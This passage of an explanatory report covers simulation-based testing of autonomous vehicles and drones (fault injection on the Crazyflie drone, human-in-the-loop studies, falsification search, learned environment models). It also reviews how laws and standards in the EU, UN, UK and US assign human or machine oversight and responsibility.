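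In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car drives on an empty track while a simulator adds a pedestrian to the data from its sensors. The test covers how the real brakes build up force and how the real tyres grip. It can't show whether the camera would have picked up a real pedestrian, because the simulator adds the pedestrian after the sensor has produced its data. *A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method for drones, called world-in-the-loop, which combines real and simulated sensor data.

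"System-in-the-loop" and "environment-in-the-loop" have no fixed place in this series. A system-in-the-loop test usually connects a complete set of onboard computers, or a whole machine, to simulated surroundings, so it overlaps with hardware and vehicle tests. It does not require a runtime monitor. Network engineers also use the term for connecting real equipment to a simulated network. Environment-in-the-loop can mean testing in real surroundings, such as rain on a test track, or studying a detailed simulation of the surroundings.

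### Ten faults in a small drone

Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, found that a test with more real parts does not always catch every fault that a more artificial test catches. They put ten faults, one at a time, into the software of the Crazyflie, a small drone with publicly available software and hardware designs. Two were old faults that the maker's engineers had struggled to reproduce, and the other eight followed descriptions of common faults in robots.

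The researchers tested each faulty version on an emulator, on the drone's real computer with simulated physics, and in real flight. In each test, the drone had ten seconds to take off, hover at half a metre and make two short sideways moves. They left the model-in-the-loop test out of the comparison because it doesn't contain the program, and they could reproduce only four of the faults in that test.

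| Fault | Disturbs software test | Disturbs hardware test | Disturbs real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command always rounded to zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting position wrong by 1.5 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent rotation data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerometer bytes swapped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two gyroscope axes swapped | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clock runs at 800 Hz, not 1,000 | No | No | Yes |
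| Motor command stored in the wrong form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position estimate runs on an imprecise timer | Yes | No | No |
| Camera data use a different timer | Yes | No | No |
| Equations use values updated too early | No | No | No |

Six faults disturbed the real flight. The software test caught five and the hardware test only three, although the hardware test used the drone's own computer. The hardware test caught fewer because its simulated readings bypassed the code that reads the motion sensor, so the swapped bytes and swapped axes in that code had no effect. Custom equipment that imitates the sensor's electrical signals could have caught both faults, at extra cost.

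Neither simulation revealed the slow clock, because both advanced the simulated physics in step with the drone's own clock. The two therefore slowed down together. In real flight, the drone kept moving at its usual pace while its software fell behind.

The software test also flagged three faults that did no harm in real flight. Two were flagged because the emulator distorted the timing. The third, the wrongly stored motor command, was flagged because the simulations used a value that the drone ignores in real flight.

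The wrong equations may be the most worrying fault. Feedback compensated for them so well that the drone flew normally, but the controller's mathematical guarantees no longer applied. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that such a fault might affect the flight only in other conditions, such as wind.

They conclude that engineers should make their test setups as different from one another as possible, not just as realistic as possible. These differences also help engineers diagnose faults. If a fault appears in the software test but not in the hardware test, they can first check the code that only the software test runs.

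Results from one drone and one short manoeuvre can't establish how often each kind of test misses faults elsewhere, but they do show that the more realistic test doesn't always catch more. Real flights were also an imperfect standard, since 4 of 30 flights with the normal software crashed at once for no apparent reason. The researchers suspected a stuck motion sensor, so they repeated the flights in which a faulty version of the software had crashed immediately.

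### People in simulators

A human-in-the-loop test puts a person at the controls of a simulated machine. The equipment ranges from a screen with a toy steering wheel to a car body on a moving platform. Researchers can give every participant the same emergency at the same point in the test, including emergencies nobody would stage on a road. They can also record where each person looks and what they do.

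Such a test gives better evidence about differences in response time than about absolute response times. If drivers respond sooner to a sound than to a light, the comparison is fair because both groups know equally well that they are in an experiment. But either group might not respond as quickly in everyday driving.

People in an hour-long simulator session expect something to happen. If the session includes four takeovers, the average wait between them is 15 minutes. The operators of Waymo's test cars in 2017 would have waited 187 hours on average. To reproduce that wait once for each of 40 participants, researchers would need 7,480 hours of simulated driving. They also can't reuse a participant for a second surprise, because people respond faster once they have practised. Even if all 40 handled their one surprise correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

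Simulator studies can overestimate takeover times as well as underestimate them. Months of routine make an operator less watchful but more familiar with the machine, and the takeovers that manufacturers reported from real roads were faster on average than those in the laboratory. A simulator study therefore can't correct its results by adding a fixed allowance for boredom.

Test cases planted during real work measure people's performance more accurately. Airport security services, for example, insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Nobody can safely fake an emergency in a moving car, but a robotaxi company could insert a recording of a school bus among the real requests sent to its remote staff.

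A simulator test can also mislead if it reproduces the effect of a fault without its cause. In 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unintended activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX without simulating a sensor failure that could trigger it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a failure set off on the two flights that crashed.

### Searching for failures automatically

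A well-trained controller may pass hundreds of simulated drives, so engineers use programs that look for drives it will fail. This is called falsification because one failure disproves the claim that the controller always meets its requirement.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, tested a simulated car that a neural network steers along a winding track. In slightly simplified notation, their model is

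dx/dt = f(x, u, e), u = g(z), z = h(x, e).

Here x is the car's state, including its position, heading and speed, and e is the environment, meaning the track and its obstacles. The function h produces the sensor reading z from x and e. The neural network g turns the reading into a command u, and f describes how the car then moves. A checking program gives the whole drive a 1 if the car reaches the end without touching an obstacle or the edge, and a 0 if not. The search has to find an environment e that leads to a 0, using as little simulation as possible.

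The sensor signal z depends on where the car has steered, so the many earlier methods that let the tester choose z as the input don't work here. The tester can choose only the environment, and the simulation has to generate the readings as the car drives.

The most economical version of their method on the hardest track works as follows.

1. The program places three obstacles at random and simulates the drive.
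2. It picks one of the scenes it has already simulated. Four times in five, it picks the scene in which the car came closest to a collision. Otherwise it picks one that helps it explore different layouts.
3. It moves one or more of the obstacles.
4. It finds the first moment at which the car could have sensed the change, and simulates the drive again only from there.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the car collides with something.

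The table gives averages over 20 searches on the hardest track. A control step is one cycle of sensing and steering.

| Search method | Scenes tested | Control steps simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm, which combines and alters earlier scenes | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising scenes | 156 | 14,411 |
| The method above | 110 | 7,518 |

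The method cut the simulation work by about two-thirds. Most of the reduction came from testing fewer scenes, and the rest from reusing the start of earlier drives. On the easiest track the advantage was smaller, and the versions that received no measure of how close the car had come to a collision did worse than random placement. Elimelech and colleagues don't claim that their method will always outperform the alternatives.

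A targeted search finds failures quickly but doesn't show how common they are. Random placement needed 240 scenes on average to find a collision, which suggests that roughly one random layout in 240 makes this controller crash. The 110 scenes of the targeted search can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the program chose them for being dangerous. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove safety either. If a car passes 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, its failure rate in scenes of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but a rate close to 0.3% would still be high for a car that meets thousands of scenes a week.

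Language models can also propose difficult scenes. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had one language model arrange obstacles for a simulated robot and another criticise the layouts. The robot completed its task in about 80% of runs with random layouts and less often with the language model's layouts. Without a description of the robot and its task, the first model put obstacles on the robot's starting point. A failure in such a scene is not evidence about the robot's performance, so somebody still has to check that each failure could really happen.

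*AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes using language models for more of the testing process. A developer would describe a test in words, such as a drone tracking a missing person in a windy canyon. Language models would then write the scenario, run it in a simulator, explain any failure from the logs and suggest harder variants. The paper describes an early design and reports no test of it. Its only figure, that automation could cut validation work by 50 to 80%, is a forecast based on interviews with practitioners. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may invent a plausible explanation for a failure, and they want every explanation to point to specific events in the log.

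### Learning the surroundings from short recordings

These searches all need a simulated environment, which takes time and expertise to write. *Virtual Environment Model Generation for CPS Goal Verification using Imitation Learning* (Shin, Shin and Bae, 2024) presents ENVI, a method that learns such an environment from recordings of the real machine.

They tried it on a LEGO vehicle with two controllers, one that kept the vehicle in a paper lane and one that kept it 200 mm behind another vehicle. Each recording lasted about 5 seconds for lane keeping and 10 for following, with 20 readings a second. They trained a neural network on these recordings to predict the next sensor reading from the previous half-second of readings and commands. The controller responds to each predicted reading and the network then predicts the next one, so the loop runs without the vehicle.

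Small errors can build up because each prediction feeds into the next. If the network erred by 0.5 mm in the same direction at every step and nothing corrected it, its prediction would be off by 100 mm after ten seconds, half the intended following distance. The most accurate version of ENVI therefore learns from its own simulated runs as well as from the recordings. A second network scores how closely those runs resemble the real ones. This version also varies its predictions at random, because real floors and sensors vary too.

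Shin and colleagues then compared simulated runs with real ones held out of training. ENVI's average error was 1.2 mm for the vehicle's largest deviation from the lane centre and 10.5 mm for the corresponding safety measure for following. The better of two standard prediction methods had errors of 1.7 and 18.8 mm. With a single training recording, ENVI did about as well as those methods with 20.

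That is an impressive result from so little driving, at least for a toy vehicle on a straight road. But the researchers trained a separate model for each version of a controller, so the results don't show whether a model learned with one version can correctly predict how the surroundings will respond to another. The twenty five-second recordings also total less than two minutes, so they are unlikely to include events such as a burst tyre or a child running into the road.

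### Where simulation and reality differ

Simulators leave out details to save computing time. Birchler and colleagues list gear slack, sensor noise and delay, and reflections in camera images among the effects that robot simulators reproduce poorly. Researchers call the resulting difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap, and can measure it by comparing a machine's path in simulation with its path in the real world.

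If a simulated car stops in 20 m and the real one takes 22 m, engineers can correct the model. But a model that matches reality on dry tarmac may still be wrong on ice. Checking this often requires the dangerous experiments that the simulation was meant to replace.

A common remedy is to vary the simulation at random, with different grip, lighting and delays in each run, so that the result doesn't depend on one guess about the real conditions. This helps if the true conditions lie within the range the engineers chose. Other engineers reconstruct the surroundings of real drone flights in a simulator, so that a tester can start from a real case and then change it.

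A test also needs a rule for deciding whether the machine passed. It is easy to check whether a vehicle avoided a collision, but harder to check whether it drove considerately. Birchler and colleagues report that common safety measures don't always match people's judgement of what is safe. An inaccurate rule can spoil a test even if the simulated physics is perfect.

Recorded traffic avoids some of these problems because the people and the road were real, but the recorded road users can't respond to the software under test. Suppose a car drove at 15 m/s with another car 15 m behind it at the same speed. Engineers replay the recording with new software that slows the front car to 10 m/s. The recorded car behind continues at 15 m/s and hits it three seconds later, although a real driver would almost certainly have braked.

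The opposite error is more dangerous. A driver who gave way in the recording will give way in every replay, however aggressively the new software merges. An unsafe change can then look like an improvement, because the car gets through faster without hitting anyone.

Replays are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether new software detects a cyclist that the old version missed. Companies can also run new software in "shadow mode", in which it receives live sensor data in a real car but controls nothing. This shows what the software would have commanded but not what would have happened next. To learn that, a tester needs simulated people who react, and the result depends on how accurately they are modelled.

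### Which claims have to wait for operating records

Tests before deployment are good at showing what a machine can do under stated conditions, but much worse at showing how often those conditions hold. What the tests can and cannot show well differs among the three designs.

| Control design | Tests can support before deployment | Only operating records can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | An alert person can notice, understand and act in time | How often people are alert after months of routine, and how often they approve a wrong action |
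| System-in-the-loop | The monitor responds correctly and quickly enough to listed hazards and sensor faults | How often it intervenes needlessly, and which faults nobody listed |
| Environment-in-the-loop | The machine obeys a closure or speed message, and responds safely when messages stop | How often messages are late or wrong, and how other people adapt to the machine |

Evidence gathered before deployment is usually strongest for self-monitoring, because engineers can add a formal proof of the monitor's logic and measure its speed on the real computer. For a human supervisor, attention during uneventful work matters most, and a short test can barely measure it. For the surroundings, a company can test every condition in its operational design domain, but it can't control how road crews and other drivers behave.

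Collecting enough operating data takes a long time when the event being measured is rare. If crashes occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when N is about 3/r. American roads have very roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they do better. Waymo's cars had driven slightly less than that without a human driver by June 2026, over several years and many versions of the software.

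Companies can get an answer sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard braking or wrong turns into closed lanes. They then also need operating records to show that these events predict serious crashes.

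## What laws and standards require

Regulators must decide what to allow before hundreds of millions of miles of operating records exist. Their rules differ in how much they rely on a person, on a machine that checks itself, or on limits set by the surroundings. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Correction it mainly relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A person on the loop | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
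| EU Machinery Regulation | All three | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | The machine | Passed a vote in June 2026, not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The machine, with a licensed company behind it | Law since May 2024, full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| US federal vehicle standards | None yet for automated driving | Work on a standard began in March 2026 |
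| California's vehicle rules | The machine, remote staff and emergency geofences | New version approved in April 2026 |
| FAA Part 108 for drones | The machine and traffic services | Proposed in August 2025, not final |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement, though not before every shot | Reissued in January 2023 |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. The Act's main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

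- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it, with a button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

The maker has to provide these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

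Article 14 mostly requires people on the loop, meaning that the machine may act without approval as long as someone can step in. It requires people in the loop only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 publications on the Act and treat the two arrangements as parts of a spectrum of automation. They link oversight closely to explanations, which overseers need to interpret what the system does. On that reading, the Act relies on explanations as a remedy, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* questions.

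Article 14 also sets no response time, so a maker could fit a stop button that nobody could press soon enough. A regulator could object on the basis of the word "effectively", but would have no specific time limit to apply.

The EU AI Act largely exempts products that fall under EU laws on cars, trains and drones. Article 14, the best-known legal requirement for human oversight, therefore does not apply directly to most vehicles, including robotaxis. Instead, the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those other laws. Article 14 could still apply to the infrastructure around a robotaxi, since the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

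Article 14 does not yet apply. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the legislators wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first.

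### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The same agreement included a promise of "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety". Makers of factory robots and driverless warehouse trucks will therefore mainly follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies more than eighteen months before the AI Act's rules for products. The regulation's safety requirements are also more specific about control than the AI Act's.

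If a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed area with guards or protective devices, or have devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby.

Where relevant, such a machine also needs a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine may not run unless the supervisory function is active.

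These provisions avoid some of the problems seen on the roads. The supervisor has no command that would make the machine perform a dangerous manoeuvre. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, so the provisions do not rely on someone spotting every hazard by watching a screen, although the machine can report only the dangers it detects.

### The UN rules on automated driving

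On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards voted for two texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Both rely mainly on the machine. While the system is active, it must do all the driving. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A June amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) concerns what the manufacturer must document about failures, including fallback operation, redundancy and the removal of automated functions.

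To demonstrate all this, the maker needs a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring after sale. The drafts depend more on these than on tests with a pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is sensible because a fixed set of tests can establish little about rare events, but it also means that officials have to judge a long argument written by the company that wants to sell the car.

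The UN Regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The Global Technical Regulation does not bind manufacturers by itself, but each country that voted for it must start its own procedure to make it national law.

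The United States voted for the text but may find it hard to copy. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a US vehicle standard must use objective terms, with test procedures that let a maker ensure its vehicles comply. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun writing performance requirements for automated driving. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that makers should "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. He aims to finish them before the end of President Trump's term. Objective tests are easier to enforce than a safety case, but companies will be tempted to design vehicles just to pass them.

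### The user-in-charge and the licensed operator in Britain

Under the UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that needs a person on the loop is therefore not self-driving in British law, and its driver remains responsible for what it does.

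For a car that qualifies, the Act provides for two kinds of journey. In the first kind, a person in the car, the user-in-charge, must be in a position to take control. This person generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. The car can issue a transition demand, a request to take over within a set period. When the period ends, the user-in-charge becomes responsible for the driving again, whether or not they have taken the wheel. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user-in-charge who fails to respond.

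Whether this is fair depends on the length of that period. About one in twenty of the older drivers who had been reading probably needed more than 7.8 seconds. UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after its request before it begins to stop by itself, except in emergencies. That would be long enough for most of these drivers.

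On the other kind of journey, nobody in the car has any duty to drive. A licensed company, the no-user-in-charge operator, has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves staffing levels and response times to regulations, so the handling of another power cut like San Francisco's would depend more on the regulations than on the Act. A separate company, usually the maker, is responsible for the car driving safely and legally. It is a crime for either company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, and senior managers can be personally liable.

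Most of this is not yet in effect. In 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for pilot services before then.

### Remote staff in the United States

The US has no federal standard for the people who assist robotaxis remotely. After an inquiry into seven companies, Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the practice. Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but can add new risks without proper oversight.

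NHTSA does not appear to have opened such an investigation or to have answered him publicly. Its notice of 31 July reviews more than a year of work on automated vehicles but mentions neither his request nor remote assistance. The closest it has come to a response is new technical guidance, the first since 2017, which includes remote assistance among the key safety areas. The guidance is not binding, but Senator Markey's office says he is working on legislation that would be.

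One company, Zoox, is required to keep all its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA set this condition in July 2026 when it exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from several vehicle standards, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. Zoox needed the exemption before it could carry paying passengers. It must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, and the agency can withdraw the exemption. The location requirement changes little for now, because Zoox had already told Markey that its remote staff were in the country. It does not apply to Waymo, whose cars have ordinary controls and need no such exemption, so Waymo can keep using agents in the Philippines.

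Unusually, the exemption also lets NHTSA adjust the operating limits through successive authorisations as the software improves or problems appear. This is close to the adjustable limits that Manheim proposed.

Otherwise, federal regulators mostly respond to incidents. Companies must report certain crashes, and between June and December 2025 NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

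California goes further. Its 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a remote operator with the right class of licence, a communication link between operator and car, and a training programme. Assembly Bill 1777, the state law behind the emergency geofences, also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and a two-way voice link in the car, so that a firefighter beside it can speak to a remote human operator. The rules the state approved in April 2026 give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency workers, far less time than dispatchers had waited during the San Francisco power cut.

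### From pilot to supervisor: the FAA's Part 108

Under Part 107, the current US rules for small commercial drones, a certificated remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight and normally keeps the drone in sight. Flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The proposed Part 108 would replace those waivers with general rules. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), it would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying below 400 feet.

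The proposal divides up the pilot's work.

| Duty | Part 107 | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and avoiding other aircraft | The pilot, by eye | The drone's automation |
| Keeping drones apart | The pilots | Approved data services that compare planned routes |
| Watching over flights | The pilot, one drone at a time | A flight coordinator, who intervenes where the design allows |
| Answering for safety | The pilot | An operations supervisor, within a company that holds a permit or certificate |
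| Giving way | The drone yields to all crewed aircraft | Some crewed aircraft must yield to the drone |

Neither the coordinator nor the supervisor would need a pilot's certificate. The company would have to train its staff, keep detailed records and ensure that people are fit for duty (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). It would also need approval for the area before flying there (Knobbe Martens, *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*, 2025).

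The change to the right of way is the most disputed part. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to give way to a drone, except near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This makes the automation's task much easier, because it can rely on radio signals to detect the aircraft it must avoid. But the pilot of an aircraft that does not broadcast would have to see and avoid the drone, and may not be able to. The FAA's guidance on collision avoidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see an object, recognise the danger and turn away. If the aircraft and the drone are closing at 60 m/s, the pilot has to spot the drone from 750 m away. At that distance, a drone one metre across looks about as big as a one-euro coin 17 m away.

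The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

Part 108 is not yet final. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July. The rule's legal deadline is 7 December. The final text is not public, so any of these duties could still change.

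### Human judgement over weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people read it that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it permits such weapons under certain conditions.

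A commander may therefore exercise judgement before the system fires. Suppose a ship's captain switches on a defensive system for one hour in a given sector, and it then shoots down incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. The captain still judged whether to use force when switching the system on.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, a limit set by the surroundings. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator, so it also has to monitor itself. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

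How much human control the directive requires depends on what counts as "appropriate", and it gives no fixed measure. Its defenders can reply that no single measure would suit both a missile defence system with seconds to act and a drone that searches for targets over several hours. The directive is also an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

### Technical standards

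Laws usually state a goal and leave standards bodies to specify the technical details. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, though under much EU product law a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply.

Technical safety standards mostly address the machine rather than the person supervising it. ASTM F3269 describes how to use runtime assurance to limit the behavior of complex functions in aircraft. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics in cars, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed, such as when a camera system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a self-driving product should contain. Standard methods for measuring reliability are much easier to find for runtime monitors than for human supervisors.

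### Does it help to name a responsible person?

A rule that names a responsible person or company gives them a reason to prevent harm and gives victims and police somebody to deal with. California police used to have nobody to cite when a driverless car made an illegal turn, but they can now send a notice to the company. One of Human Rights Watch's main objections to fully autonomous weapons was that it may be neither fair nor possible to punish a commander or programmer for what such a weapon does.

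Critics answer that the named person may have had no real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies then make flawed systems look acceptable.

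The Tempe crash is the usual example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although the NTSB had found serious failings in how Uber supervised its operators and designed its software.

But she could probably have prevented or softened the crash by watching the road instead of her phone. If the law excused every supervisor because attention fades, supervisors would have less reason to put their phones away. The critics' best reply is that punishment can deter choices, such as watching a screen, but not involuntary lapses, which also affect people who are trying to pay attention. This suggests a narrower rule that holds the supervisor responsible for deliberate neglect and the company responsible for failures it should have expected.

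Courts can also divide the blame. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash that happened while the driver was using Autopilot and reaching for his dropped phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company. The controller who gave the fatal instruction had been working alone, and he could not be tried because a bereaved father had killed him in 2004.

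Under a 2018 British law, if an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove which engineer or supervisor made the mistake in order to be compensated.

Moving responsibility to a company has its own weakness, because a large firm may treat fines as a running cost. That is a good reason for the British provision on senior managers, who can hire more staff, change a confirmation rule or withdraw the fleet, which a supervisor usually lacks the authority to do. Green would go further and require an organisation to show, before it uses a system, that its human overseers can do their job. Article 26 of the AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring overseers to have competence and authority, but it doesn't require a test of whether they catch errors.

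Remote assistants would benefit most from such a test. Texas law generally treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences. Responsibility for passing the school bus in Austin should therefore fall on Waymo, which designed the procedure, rather than on the agent who answered "No".
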